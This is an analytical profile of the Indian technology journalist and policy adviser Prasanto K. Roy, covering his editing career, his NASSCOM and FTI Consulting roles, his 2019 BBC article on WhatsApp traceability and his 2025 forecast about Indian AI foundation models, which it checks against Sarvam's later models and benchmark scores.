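# Prasanto K. Roy: from technology editor to policy adviser and commentator on AI in India

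## Career: CyberMedia, NASSCOM and FTI Consulting

Prasanto K. Roy is an Indian technology journalist who became an adviser on technology policy. He edited computer magazines in Delhi in the 1990s and 2000s, worked for the trade association of India's technology industry, and in 2018 joined a consultancy that advises companies on public policy and reputation. He has also written for the BBC and other news organisations, and in 2025 he commented on Indian AI models and on how India should regulate AI.

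None of Roy's documented posts involved building or researching AI systems, so people probably ask him about AI policy because the subject fell to institutions he already knew. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on India's rules for internet companies, and AI came to it partly through that work. In January 2026, for example, the ministry was unhappy with the social network X's reply about the misuse of its chatbot Grok to make explicit images, according to headlines on *Aashish Aryan* (2026), a reporter's page at Business Standard. Roy had reported on internet companies for years, then spent several more representing or advising them.

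### CyberMedia and Trivone

CyberMedia publishes magazines and websites for people who buy, sell or manage technology. Pradeep Gupta and his family launched the company in 1982. Its nine titles have a combined 1.5 million readers, according to CMR's *Pradeep Gupta*, a profile from a firm that Gupta also chairs. Dataquest, the oldest title, covers market trends, corporate users' needs and chief executives' views, and runs annual surveys, according to its *About Us*. PCQuest followed in July 1987 and was originally called PC World India, according to Rajguru's *35 Years of PCQuest*. Roy edited PCQuest, which was the more hands-on of the two magazines.

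The date of his appointment there is unknown, but he held the post by 1994. That year PCQuest opened a bulletin board, a computer that readers could dial into by phone to exchange messages and technical advice. According to PCQuest's *1987*, a list of the magazine's firsts, the computer was initially in the editor's home. It was a PC with 1 MB of memory, a 16.8 kbps modem and one phone line.

PCQuest also began reviewing products in 1993 and later set up a test laboratory, PCQ Labs, which the magazine calls the first independent one at an Indian magazine. Readers used the reviews to decide what to buy, so the magazine put rival products through comparable tests and reported which did better. The laboratory started with PCs and peripherals and later added servers, firewalls and corporate anti-virus software. Editing such reviews requires knowing what a product does as well as what its maker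 claims, which is useful training for later judging whether a proposed rule is technically workable.

In August 1995 PCQuest put a CD-ROM containing IBM's OS/2 Warp operating system on its cover. Roy (2022), in *How PCQ became a Market Maker*, recalls sharing a lunch table that summer with a computer dealer at Nehru Place, Delhi's big electronics market. The dealer had bought two copies of the issue and had taken orders for five CD-ROM drives that day. Roy claims more broadly that the magazine, its discs and its laboratory changed India's technology market. PCQuest also credits the disc with a significant effect on drive sales. Both have an interest in the claim, and one dealer's orders on one day are weak evidence of a national effect, though the free disc plausibly sold some drives because readers needed one to use it.

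A 2011 conference biography on Sched lists Roy as president and chief editor of CyberMedia's "ICT group", ten information technology and telecom titles that included the web portal CIOL.com. Later biographies shorten this to president of CyberMedia, which makes the job sound larger than it was. Consultancy.in's *FTI Consulting promotes Prasanto Roy to Managing Director* (2022) says he was president and chief editor for over ten years. His role at Dataquest is unclear. As a CyberMedia technology title, it presumably came under his group, but none of these biographies gives him a post on the magazine.

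He kept writing columns as chief editor. *The Future of Media?*, an undated column from when India had about 250 million mobile phones, reviews the technologies that people had expected to replace the printed magazine. Bulletin boards had not done so, and the web replaced them. Print had also survived the dot-com boom and bust, and it remained strong even in the United States, which he put five years ahead of India in online use. The mobile phone was the next challenger, and he suspected that the coming decade would bring a closer mix of print, online and mobile.

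In this chatty piece, which opens with a recipe for sweets soaked in rum, Roy argues that new channels tend to get absorbed into the old business. The argument's weakness is that it rests on print having survived so far. He also gave no figures for print's future share of the mix, so almost any outcome short of print's disappearance would have fitted his forecast. He is more exact about the 1990s. He wrote that the magazine gave away 40,000 of the OS/2 discs and, over the years, a couple of million copies of Linux, the free operating system. A CD held half a gigabyte and cost 15 rupees, less than any printed magazine.

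Roy left CyberMedia sometime between that 2011 biography and early 2015. MediaNews4U's *Trivone Gets New Media Services Head* (2015), published on 5 February, refers to his CyberMedia post in the past tense and calls him a digital and media consultant. As head of media services at Trivone, a digital content company, he was to look after the technology sites techtree.com, cxotoday.com and channeltimes.com, along with non-technology properties. Trivone's promoter, L. Subramanyan, had worked with him before and praised his writing and his grasp of technology.

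According to the same announcement, Roy studied physics at St Stephen's College in Delhi, sat on expert panels and juries for NASSCOM and other industry bodies, and was active in forums on green building and energy. His house in South Delhi had a five-star rating under an Indian scheme for green homes, and MediaNews4U called it the country's first certified green home. This interest later reappeared in his consulting work.

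How long he stayed at Trivone is unknown. When FTI Consulting hired him in 2018, its announcement mentioned CyberMedia and NASSCOM but not Trivone, and Consultancy.in's account also omits the job. His stay may have been short, or the job may have been left out to keep the press release brief.

### NASSCOM

NASSCOM, the National Association of Software and Services Companies, is the industry's trade association and lobby group. Technology companies founded it in 1988 and fund it. By 2017–18 it had around 2,300 members, both Indian and multinational, which together earned 95 per cent of the industry's revenue, according to its annual report, *Inclusively India*. The association sends delegations abroad, runs events and publishes research, but much of its work is telling ministries and regulators what its members want.

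Roy joined NASSCOM after February 2015, was there by November 2017 and had left by August 2018. The exact dates are not public. Consultancy.in gives his title as vice president, heading the association's domestic market work and its internet and e-commerce council. FTI Consulting calls the council the Internet, Mobile and E-Commerce Council, and others call it the Internet Council, but these appear to be the same body. None of his biographies mentions a role in social programmes, which belong to a separate organisation, the NASSCOM Foundation.

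As a vice president, Roy was a member of staff. The council's chairman in early 2016 was the businessman Sanjeev Bikhchandani, and its public statements from those months carry his name or that of NASSCOM's president, R. Chandrashekhar. They may not reflect Roy's own views, because a trade association's position is a compromise among its members, and the staff who help prepare it need not agree with all of it.

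Net neutrality was one of the questions that came before the council. It is the principle that telecom operators should not favour some sites or apps over others in price or speed. In India the dispute was mostly about price. Under "zero rating", an operator lets customers use selected services without paying for the data. Facebook offered a bundle of free services called Free Basics (earlier internet.org), and the operator Airtel had a scheme called Airtel Zero. Supporters of such plans could point to the many Indians who were not yet online. Opponents feared that whoever chose the free services would also determine which internet companies succeeded.

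In April 2015, NASSCOM opposed both zero rating and the licensing of companies that supply content and apps (Singh, 2015, *Net Neutrality*). By January 2016 it was calling Airtel Zero and Free Basics unacceptable, according to Governance Now's *NASSCOM against internet gatekeepers*. But NASSCOM (2016) wanted the telecom regulator to be able to allow special prices for certain classes of service in the public interest. The operator would have to prove the public benefit and get approval beforehand, and an independent non-profit body would own and manage the scheme. NASSCOM had consulted its members, start-ups, Facebook executives and the Save the Internet campaign before settling on this position, and the exception looks like a result of those talks.

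On 8 February 2016, the regulator banned discriminatory prices for data. In *Why did India fall out with Facebook over 'net neutrality'?*, Ghoshal (2016) judged that the ban effectively killed Free Basics in India. The regulator still allowed reduced tariffs in a public emergency, a narrower exception than NASSCOM had proposed. NASSCOM nevertheless congratulated the regulator and presented the emergency provision as in line with its own advice.

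Roy is known to have been on NASSCOM's staff only during a later stage of the dispute. On 28 November 2017, NASSCOM (2017) welcomed the regulator's further recommendations, which would stop operators from selectively speeding up, slowing down or blocking lawful content. The statement does not mention him. The government added a duty of equal treatment to telecom licences in September 2018, after he had left (NASSCOM, 2020).

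Some of NASSCOM's other work in those years was closer to what Roy would later write about. In 2017 it was pressing for a data protection law together with the Data Security Council of India, a body it had helped to create. On 31 July, MeitY set up the committee that would draft one, according to *New Data Protection Law Must Not Limit Data Collection*. NASSCOM was also working on the liability of intermediaries, which in Indian law are services that carry or host other people's content. Many of the later arguments about online platforms concern how far a messaging app or a marketplace is legally responsible for what its users do. Unlike a magazine editor, who can simply publish a verdict, a lobbyist has to find a position that competing companies will all sign and that an official might accept.

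In November 2017, Roy asked in an article for ThePrint whether demonetisation, the government's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes on 8 November 2016, had pushed Indians into digital payments. *A year after demonetisation* (2017) identifies him as a NASSCOM vice-president and head of its Internet Council, writing in a personal capacity.

His answer was a qualified yes. With cash gone, people had no alternative, and most of the 220 million users of Paytm, the biggest mobile wallet, had signed up in the three months after the announcement. The spike settled as notes returned to cash machines, but use kept growing across most payment systems, and he expected volumes to double that fiscal year. Roy also pointed out that the push for digital payments had begun nearly a year before the withdrawal. Some of the lasting growth might therefore have come without demonetisation, and the article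 does not try to separate the two causes.

The piece was less enthusiastic about the withdrawal than his employer had been. In a statement carried by Business Standard in November 2016, NASSCOM had called it a "masterstroke" against untaxed money. Roy wrote about payments and did not argue over whether the withdrawal was a masterstroke or a disaster. A meeting chaired by the home minister had shortlisted a "security fee" on every digital transaction to deal with fraud, and Roy called the fee "a terrible idea for an aspiring Digital India".

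He was warmer about a finance ministry committee's plan for digital payments, which he ranked among the most progressive in the world. NASSCOM had sat on that committee, as the article mentions in passing. His objection to the fee and his praise for the plan both suited the member companies he worked for. Both judgements may still be right, but the article can't show how far his own views differed from those companies' interests.

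### FTI Consulting

FTI Consulting (2018) announced Roy's appointment on 23 August 2018. He joined in Delhi as a senior director in Strategic Communications, the segment of the US-listed consultancy that advises companies on public policy and reputation. He was to advise technology, media and telecommunications companies, and others adapting to the digital economy. Paul Downie, who chaired the segment in Asia Pacific, said global clients faced a changing policy environment and cited Roy's "deep technology policy expertise". In other words, FTI hired him for his knowledge of how Indian rules are made and of the people and companies involved.

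By April 2022 he was a managing director, the title given with his PCQuest reminiscence that month. Consultancy.in reported the promotion on 10 May and said the rank corresponds to partner at a privately held consultancy. By then he worked on technology, fintech, energy and sustainability. PRmoment's *FTI Consulting promotes Prasanto K. Roy to MD, Delhi* describes the work as executive communications, public advocacy and corporate reputation, with advice to senior managers on technology and energy-transition policy. The backgrounds of the people who joined the team at the same time suggest what kind of work it did. One had led tax policy work at a legal think tank, another had run a policy consultancy, and a third had worked on a politician's election campaign.

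Consultancy.in also credits him with an extensive career in communications and public advocacy before FTI. That cannot be right as it stands, because the same article describes two decades as a technology editor followed by a post at NASSCOM. The claim seems to be based on his job description at FTI rather than on his earlier work.

NASSCOM represented an industry and published its positions, so an outsider could compare what Roy wrote with what his employer wanted. A consultancy such as FTI instead advises individual clients, mostly in private, and none of the three notices about him names one. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether, when he comments on a rule that affects technology companies, a company with a stake in it was paying for his advice. It is also unknown whether he still worked at FTI when he spoke about AI in 2025.

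He continued to write for the general press. By 2015 his outlets included BBC News, Al Jazeera, the Indian news agency IANS and major Indian newspapers. Consultancy.in later also listed India Today and Hindustan Times, as well as appearances on the BBC and the Indian broadcaster NDTV. *Mobile data*, which he wrote for the BBC, examined why India had the world's cheapest mobile internet. A gigabyte cost $0.26 there, against $6.66 in Britain and $12.37 in the United States, and many Indian users reported paying less than $0.10. The BBC described him as a technology writer. He was already at FTI in 2019, when the BBC published his article on the government's wish to trace WhatsApp messages.

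## The 2019 BBC article on tracing WhatsApp messages

In late 2019 the Indian government was preparing rules that would make messaging services identify who had first sent a message, a duty known as traceability. Roy explained the plan to BBC readers in *Why India wants to track WhatsApp messages*. He took the problem behind it seriously but gave more space to the plan's drawbacks, and he proposed no alternative.

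### The killings and the draft rules

In 2017 and 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and other platforms, and mobs killed innocent passers-by. Roy put the toll at more than 40 deaths. *Understanding the Encryption Debate in India* (Burman and Jha, 2021), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at 34 in nine states. A forwarded message could reach tens of thousands of people within hours, and by then it was almost impossible to counter. In 2018, a mob attacked a man whom officials had hired to tour villages with a loudspeaker and tell people not to believe rumours on social media.

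WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages and limited forwarding to five groups at a time, down from 250. The government wanted more, and in late 2018 MeitY proposed new rules for intermediaries that could make a platform liable for its users' posts if it failed to trace a message's originator. The draft also called for automated tools to remove unlawful content.

### Why encryption makes tracing hard

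WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Suppose Asha sends Bilal a rumour. In outline, her phone locks the text with Bilal's public key, a code that anyone can use to lock a message for him. WhatsApp's servers carry the locked text to Bilal's phone, which opens it with a private key that only he has. If Bilal forwards the rumour to Chitra, his phone locks the text again with her public key. The servers have now carried two locked messages, and WhatsApp can't read them to see that they match.

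Now suppose the rumour leads to a killing and the police find it on Chitra's phone. They can see that Bilal sent it to her, but WhatsApp has no record linking Bilal's copy to Asha's. WhatsApp could start keeping such records, but it can't predict which messages the police will ask about. It would have to keep them for every message, even though the power to trace is meant for a few serious cases.

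Photos and videos are a partial exception. WhatsApp's servers can estimate how often users forward a particular encrypted file, according to the Internet Society's *Traceability and Cybersecurity* (2020), a summary of workshops with more than 50 technical and policy experts. An investigator with an unencrypted copy of the file might reconstruct some of its history, but this would in effect remove the confidentiality of those messages.

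The best-known proposal for tracing text messages came from V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and a member of the government's National Security Advisory Board. In July 2019 he told the Madras High Court that WhatsApp could add a tag to each message, as Bar and Bench's *Possible to identify originators of WhatsApp messages, IIT Madras Professor* reported. The tag would identify the originator and stay with the message as people forwarded it.

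In one version, every recipient would see the tag, according to Inc42's *Madras High Court Reviews Suggestions For Tracing WhatsApp Messages*. In the other, WhatsApp would hold a key to the encrypted tag and decrypt it under a court order. Senders could also mark a message as not for forwarding, and anyone who forwarded it anyway would count as its originator.

The government has also suggested that WhatsApp store a hash of every message, which is a short code computed from the text, and search the collection for a match. Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024) objects that anyone with access to the collection could compute the hash of a common phrase and find everybody who had sent it. It also objects that the hash would change each time the message was forwarded, because the calculation includes the sender's and recipient's keys. The two objections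 can't apply to the same design, but a hash of the text alone would reveal too much about who sent what, and a hash that includes the keys couldn't be used to trace the originator.

A third option was to use metadata, the information about who messaged whom and when, without the text itself.

### Roy's argument

Roy opens with the killings, acknowledging that the government had a real problem to solve. He then reports that India's attorney general had told the Supreme Court that the companies had "no business" operating in the country if they couldn't decrypt information for investigators. An official told Roy off the record that surveillance in China went much further. Roy agreed, since messages containing banned words disappear from the Chinese app WeChat, but the comparison does little to support the Indian plan.

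WhatsApp told Roy that its labels and limits had cut forwarding by 25 per cent, and that it banned two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. He reports these figures without comment. They don't show that dangerous rumours had become rarer, because most forwarded messages are presumably harmless.

Roy is firmest on civil liberties. Activists feared that the government would use tracing to find its critics, and he called this "no unfounded worry". People had faced sedition charges for criticising the government's crackdown in Kashmir, or for writing a letter of protest to the prime minister.

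Roy relies on WhatsApp for his account of the technology. He quotes Carl Woog, the company's global head of communications, who said that tracing was impossible with the app's encryption and would require a redesign that made the app "not fundamentally private". Woog said this in February 2019, five months before Kamakoti's report to the court. The first version of Roy's article gave no date for the remarks, and the BBC added one about a day later.

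Neither version mentions Kamakoti's proposal. Woog may still have been right, since adding tags would also mean redesigning the app. But readers got the company's objection without the most specific proposal on the other side. That omission is surprising from a former editor of a magazine known for comparative tests.

Roy also wrote that the draft would make it harder for platforms to keep their "safe harbour", a protection Indian law had given them since 2011. It meant that they weren't responsible for what customers said as long as they followed certain rules, much as a phone company isn't responsible for its customers' calls. He expected compliance to weaken companies' services worldwide, because they would struggle to maintain different apps for different countries. This is plausible for messaging, since an Indian user's conversations may include people abroad. The Internet Society later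 made a similar argument.

The draft also required any platform with more than five million users in India to have a local office. The legal definition of an intermediary was so broad that Roy thought Wikipedia might have to cut off Indian readers. If Signal or Telegram refused to comply, the government would probably tell internet providers to block them.

Roy ends the article by reporting that "public policy professionals" believed the government would rather find a solution than shut platforms down. The India policy head of a global technology company told him that bureaucrats, politicians and police officers all used WhatsApp and only wanted WhatsApp to take more serious steps. Roy notes that this person couldn't say what those steps should be.

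Roy doesn't say either. That is acceptable in an explainer, but it leaves his own position incomplete. For example, he doesn't discuss whether tracing would be tolerable if only a judge could order it, and only after a killing.

### The case for tracing and the replies

The government's demand was narrower than the attorney general's remark suggests. In 2018 a senior official told the Economic Times that the ministry did not want to read messages, but that WhatsApp should be able to say where a message came from if people had forwarded it a hundred times and it had caused disorder (Agarwal, 2018, *Find Ways to Trace Origin of Messages*). The official added that India could not allow "anonymous publishing". The IT minister also said that year that he wanted the sender's identity and location, without decryption, when messages provoked violence or other serious crimes. Roy mentions the aim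 of preventing violence but not these assurances about message content.

Some analysts found the demand reasonable and thought that metadata would be enough. Sunil Abraham, then executive director of the Centre for Internet and Society, told Agarwal that stored metadata could show who was messaging whom and how often. But he also said that WhatsApp might have to break its encryption to provide the tracing the government wanted. For example, metadata might show that Asha messaged Bilal forty times on the day a rumour spread, which could help the police choose whom to question, but it wouldn't show which message contained the rumour or who wrote it.

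Metadata also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. In a later case, Delhi police wanted information on the WhatsApp contacts of someone accused of making fake bomb threats, and a magistrate refused because disclosing it might violate other people's privacy. When the police went to the Delhi High Court, the judge asked whether everyone on the list would come under suspicion, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC flags privacy concerns after police seek info on WhatsApp contacts*. WhatsApp collects the phone numbers a user has chatted with, while Signal keeps little beyond the dates when someone registered and last connected. A metadata rule might therefore force Signal to collect more than it does now.

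Kamakoti's tag might identify the wrong originator. In a submission to the Madras court reported by Legal Era, Manoj Prabhakaran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, argued that people could falsify the tag. WhatsApp also argued that someone with a modified version of the app could attach another person's phone number to a message. The police might then arrest an innocent person on what looked like technical proof. Anyone who stole WhatsApp's key could also see when particular users were sending messages.

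Even a genuine tag may not lead to the person who invented a rumour. ARTICLE 19 (2022), a free-expression organisation, describes a case in which two people separately start chains with the same content and only one chain goes viral. It is unclear which of them the law would treat as the first originator. People can also retype a message, screenshot it or paste it in from another app. Tracing would then find the person who brought the rumour to WhatsApp, and that person may have believed it.

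Tracing might also lead other people to stop forwarding even material they had good reason to share, for fear of legal action or of putting themselves in danger, according to an expert quoted in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Why the Madras HC case on WhatsApp traceability could have wider ramifications*. Burman and Jha add that Indian law lets the central or state governments authorise interception without prior approval from a judge or other independent body. In Rajasthan, the state government admitted to ordering phone taps after politicians' conversations leaked.

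Burman (2023), in *Considering India's Encryption Policy Dilemma*, thinks that tracing could work against fake news because the people who spread it are often lazy and use whatever app is most popular. This weakens the common objection that criminals would simply switch apps, though terrorists would be more careful. Tracing probably wouldn't stop a rumour in time, but the prospect of prosecution might deter people later, so the lynchings are one of the better cases for traceability. Tracing still risks false attribution and weaker encryption, and Burman would consider it only if it didn't weaken encryption.

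### The 2021 rule and WhatsApp's lawsuit

Roy wrote that the ministry would publish its rules by January 2020. On 22 January, The Next Web's *India will force WhatsApp, Telegram to trace sensitive messages* (2020) still described them as upcoming, and the government did not introduce them until February 2021. The telecom regulator had warned in September 2020 that requiring messaging services to provide readable text could change their whole architecture and reduce users' protection. That warning was about access to content, so it applies less directly to tracing.

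The final traceability duty, Rule 4(2), requires messaging services with more than five million registered users in India to be able to identify a message's first originator when a court or the government orders it. If that person is abroad, the first person to share the message within India counts as the originator. The duty applies only to serious offences listed in the rules and doesn't require companies to hand over a message's contents. It doesn't extend to Wikipedia, because it covers services whose main business is messaging. The rules don't specify a tracing method.

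In May 2021, WhatsApp asked the Delhi High Court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond the powers granted by the parent law, and to protect the company from criminal liability for not complying, according to Supreme Today (2024). That July, The India Forum (2021) accused both sides of double standards. The government was defending Indians' privacy against WhatsApp's own terms of use while asking for every message to be traceable, and WhatsApp had not given Indian users a way to opt out of those terms.

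At a hearing on 25 April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer said that the company would leave India if it had to break its encryption, according to Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?* The judges asked whether other countries had considered the issue, and the lawyer replied that no such rule existed anywhere, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The court postponed the case until August so that related petitions could be joined to it. In November 2023, Burman had described the rules as on hold because of the litigation. Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026) reported that the challenge was still pending in August 2026.

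Roy's warning about blocking has partly come true, though not over traceability. From June 2020 the authorities blocked more than 100 apps owned by Chinese companies, according to Freedom House's *India*. In June 2026 they blocked Telegram for six days, which affected 150 million Indians, according to Narayan's *No Safe Harbour* (2026). The Delhi High Court upheld that block under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which is separate from the traceability rule. In *From Post To Platform*, Singh (2026) finds the ruling defensible on the wording of the law but complains that the court set no principle to limit when an entire platform can be blocked.

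### How the BBC described Roy

The author line under the article describes Roy as "a technology writer" and gives his social media handle. The description is accurate, but it omits his work advising technology companies at FTI Consulting, the job most relevant to an article about rules for such companies. ThePrint's 2017 author note was more informative because it named his employer at the time.

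The omission doesn't show that a client influenced the article. There is no public evidence that WhatsApp or Facebook was an FTI client, or that anyone paid Roy to take a position. He may have told the BBC about his job, and its editors may have decided not to mention it. His views aren't evidence of a client's influence either, because cryptographers and civil-liberties groups had many of the same concerns.

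The missing information matters most at the end of the article, where Roy attributes the reassuring view of the government to "public policy professionals". He was one himself by then, and his unnamed source worked for the kind of company that FTI advises. Readers who knew this might have given the passage less weight, or trusted it more because Roy knew such people well.

Burman and Jha acknowledge in their paper that WhatsApp helped to fund the research, and they say that they alone are responsible for its views. Even a disclosure this brief lets readers decide for themselves how much the funding matters.

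## The February 2025 forecast about Indian AI models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American systems, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and anyone could download it. India had no equivalent despite its millions of programmers. That February, the BBC examined why in *India seeks AI breakthrough*, which quoted Roy among others.

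### What Roy told the BBC

The BBC introduced Roy as a technology analyst, again without naming an employer. He said China and the United States had a "four to five year head-start" because they had invested heavily in research and universities and developed AI for the military and the police before turning to language models.

He also blamed India's outsourcing companies, whose trade association had once employed him. They had stayed with cheap service work and left "a huge gap" for startups to fill. Roy wasn't sure that startups and government programmes could fill it quickly. A minister had promised an Indian model in under ten months, which Roy considered a knee-jerk reaction to DeepSeek. He didn't expect India to produce anything like DeepSeek "at least for the next few years".

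The figures in the same article, all from early 2025 or before, mostly support him. China received 60 per cent of the world's AI patents between 2010 and 2022, the United States 20 per cent and India less than half a per cent. In 2023, Indian AI startups attracted a fraction of the private investment that American and Chinese startups did. The BBC compared the government's IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1 billion, with Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States, and a reported $137 billion Chinese programme running to 2030.

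These comparisons are rough. Stargate is a private venture, so its budget isn't government spending. Patents are a poor guide to who can build a good model, since judged by patents alone, China would have been three times as far along as the United States. India also did well on some measures. It supplied 15 per cent of the world's AI workers, although a growing number were leaving, and it ranked in the top five on a Stanford index of national AI activity.

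### What building a foundation model takes

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which developers then adapt for chatbots and other applications. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each error changes the parameters slightly. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever produced good results.

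*Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, did this. The larger model, Sarvam 105B, was trained on 12 trillion tokens of code, web text, mathematics and other material, with a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The company generated some of this text artificially, which is one way round the shortage of Indian-language data that the BBC had described. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each of its expert layers has 128 specialised parts and uses only a few of them for any one token. About 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, so it needs less computing power to train and run.

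A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam 105B, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. A thousand modern chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about three weeks to perform them.

A company has to pay for data, staff and failed experiments as well as the final training run. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI literacy consultancy, made a similar point to the BBC about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had supposedly spent on its model. He said there was "much more capital behind it" and that India lacked investors willing to wait long enough for a return.

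### The IndiaAI Mission and its critics

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, before R1 existed, so only the ten-month deadline can have been a reaction to DeepSeek. The mission's budget is 103.7 billion rupees. Much of its help to model builders is cheaper computing. About 20 startups have used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, at a 40 per cent discount. According to Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that the subsidy went to the cloud companies that own the chips and that the government paid Sarvam nothing directly.

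The state was due to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in exchange for the computing support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The plan was tied to a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The round equalled nearly a third of the mission's budget, so by 2026 at least one Indian company could raise the kind of money Bindra had found lacking.

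By 8 October 2026 the mission had committed 12.75 billion rupees in computing subsidies. About 83 per cent went to companies and groups building foundation models, and 0.8 per cent to researchers and students, according to a ThePrint analysis cited by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* They argue that the government should create the conditions for a whole industry instead of backing a few champions. Their criticism also bears on Roy's first claim, that the American and Chinese lead came from long investment in research, because very little of this subsidy goes to research.

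The government's case for homegrown models is partly about language. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a paper from PIB, the government's press office, says these models should learn from Indian languages, local data and real conditions. Experts cited by the BBC also made the strategic argument that a country relying on foreign models is exposed to sanctions.

Others thought India should use existing models. Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the AI startup Krutrim, wrote in early 2025 that India could build on open models like DeepSeek "to leapfrog our own AI progress". The debate was still going on in mid-2026. In Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa favoured smaller, specialised models, while the chip engineer Vinod Dham wanted India to master foundation models first. The brokerage Bernstein warned that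 owning applications wasn't enough and that India risked permanent dependence, as Business Today reported in *India needs its own DeepSeek to avoid AI dependence, warns Bernstein* (2026).

Roy's forecast doesn't settle this dispute, because someone who agreed that an Indian DeepSeek was years away could conclude either that India should spend more or that it shouldn't try. Dependence is also less of a concern with open models than with rented ones, because nobody can switch off a model that an Indian company has already downloaded, though its developer could withhold the next version.

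### Testing the forecast

The government's ten-month target, counted from February 2025, ended in December. Sarvam announced its 105B and 30B models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LLM Stats, a site that tracks models, lists 6 March as the larger model's release date. Sarvam had an earlier model, Sarvam M, but it was adapted from Mistral Small, a French model. If Sarvam 105B counts as the promised equivalent, the government missed its target by two or three months.

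Roy was therefore right to doubt the deadline. But finishing a few months late doesn't show that the target was foolish, and the deadline may even have sped up the work. Calling the target a knee-jerk reaction is a claim about the minister's motives, and the only evidence for it is the timing.

The larger forecast depends on what "like DeepSeek" means, which Roy doesn't explain in the BBC's quotation. It could mean a model that an Indian team trained from scratch, or one that also has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run it. On the most demanding reading, the model would also have to be close to the best in the world, as R1 was when it appeared.

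Sarvam 105B meets the first two conditions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) that Sarvam trained the model from scratch in India on computing power from the mission, and that its licence allows commercial use. The firm also scored both models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and other tasks.

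| Model | From scratch | Parameters in billions (active) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Yes | 685 (37) | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | Yes | 685 (37) | 27 |
| Sarvam 105B | Yes | 106 (10) | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | Yes | 32 (2.4) | 12 |
| Sarvam M | No | 23.6 | 8 |

The score for the original R1 comes from Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis data from April 2026. Artificial Analysis published Sarvam's scores the same month, so the R1 and Sarvam scores are probably comparable, although Dataconomy doesn't name the version of the index. The score for the May update comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

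Sarvam 105B performed about as well as the original R1, with less than a sixth of its size. If Roy meant a model as good as R1, which was then in the news, his forecast turned out to be wrong in little more than a year.

By 2026, however, that standard was low. Other open models of about the same size as Sarvam 105B scored higher, including Mistral Small 4 with 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with 33. On a hard test of coding and computer use, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time, against 20.5 per cent for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air. It also scored badly on factual knowledge because it tended to guess when it should have declined to answer. But it beat GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that involve using tools over several steps.

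Sarvam AI's own comparison is more favorable to its model, which beats the May version of R1 on five of nine tests, including two mathematics competitions and a web-browsing test, and loses on four, including software repair. On the independent index, the same two models are nine points apart. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons, since the index also covers factual guessing and terminal work, where Sarvam's model is weak.

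Sarvam released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. The company places it among "Flash-Lite" models, the small and cheap class, so it isn't presenting the model as a rival to the strongest systems. The supporting results come from the company's internal testing. In late November, Artificial Analysis' page *Sarvam* had no score for the model on the firm's current index.

The other Indian models mostly target language and speech. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) reports that Gnani.ai and BharatGen, a project led from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, unveiled theirs alongside Sarvam's in February 2026. BharatGen covers all 22 of India's officially listed languages and combines text, speech and vision, according to *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage* (Free Press Journal). That may be more useful to many Indians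 than a slightly higher index score, but DeepSeek became famous for other reasons.

On 26 November the government launched Chariot-1, from another startup in the mission, IANS reported in *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026) gives the size of its largest language model as 11 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. The "first" in that headline is wrong because Sarvam's models came earlier. Chariot-1 is far smaller than R1, and its smaller versions can run on laptops and phones.

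### Chinese models on Sarvam's platform

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam itself began selling access to Chinese models. Its new service, Token Factory, runs them on GPUs in India and charges by the token. The catalogue includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as well as Sarvam 105B, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

The launch caused an online backlash because Sarvam was one of the main advocates of Indian independence in AI (Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash*, 2026). That same week, another co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned that foreign models could make India a digital colony (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

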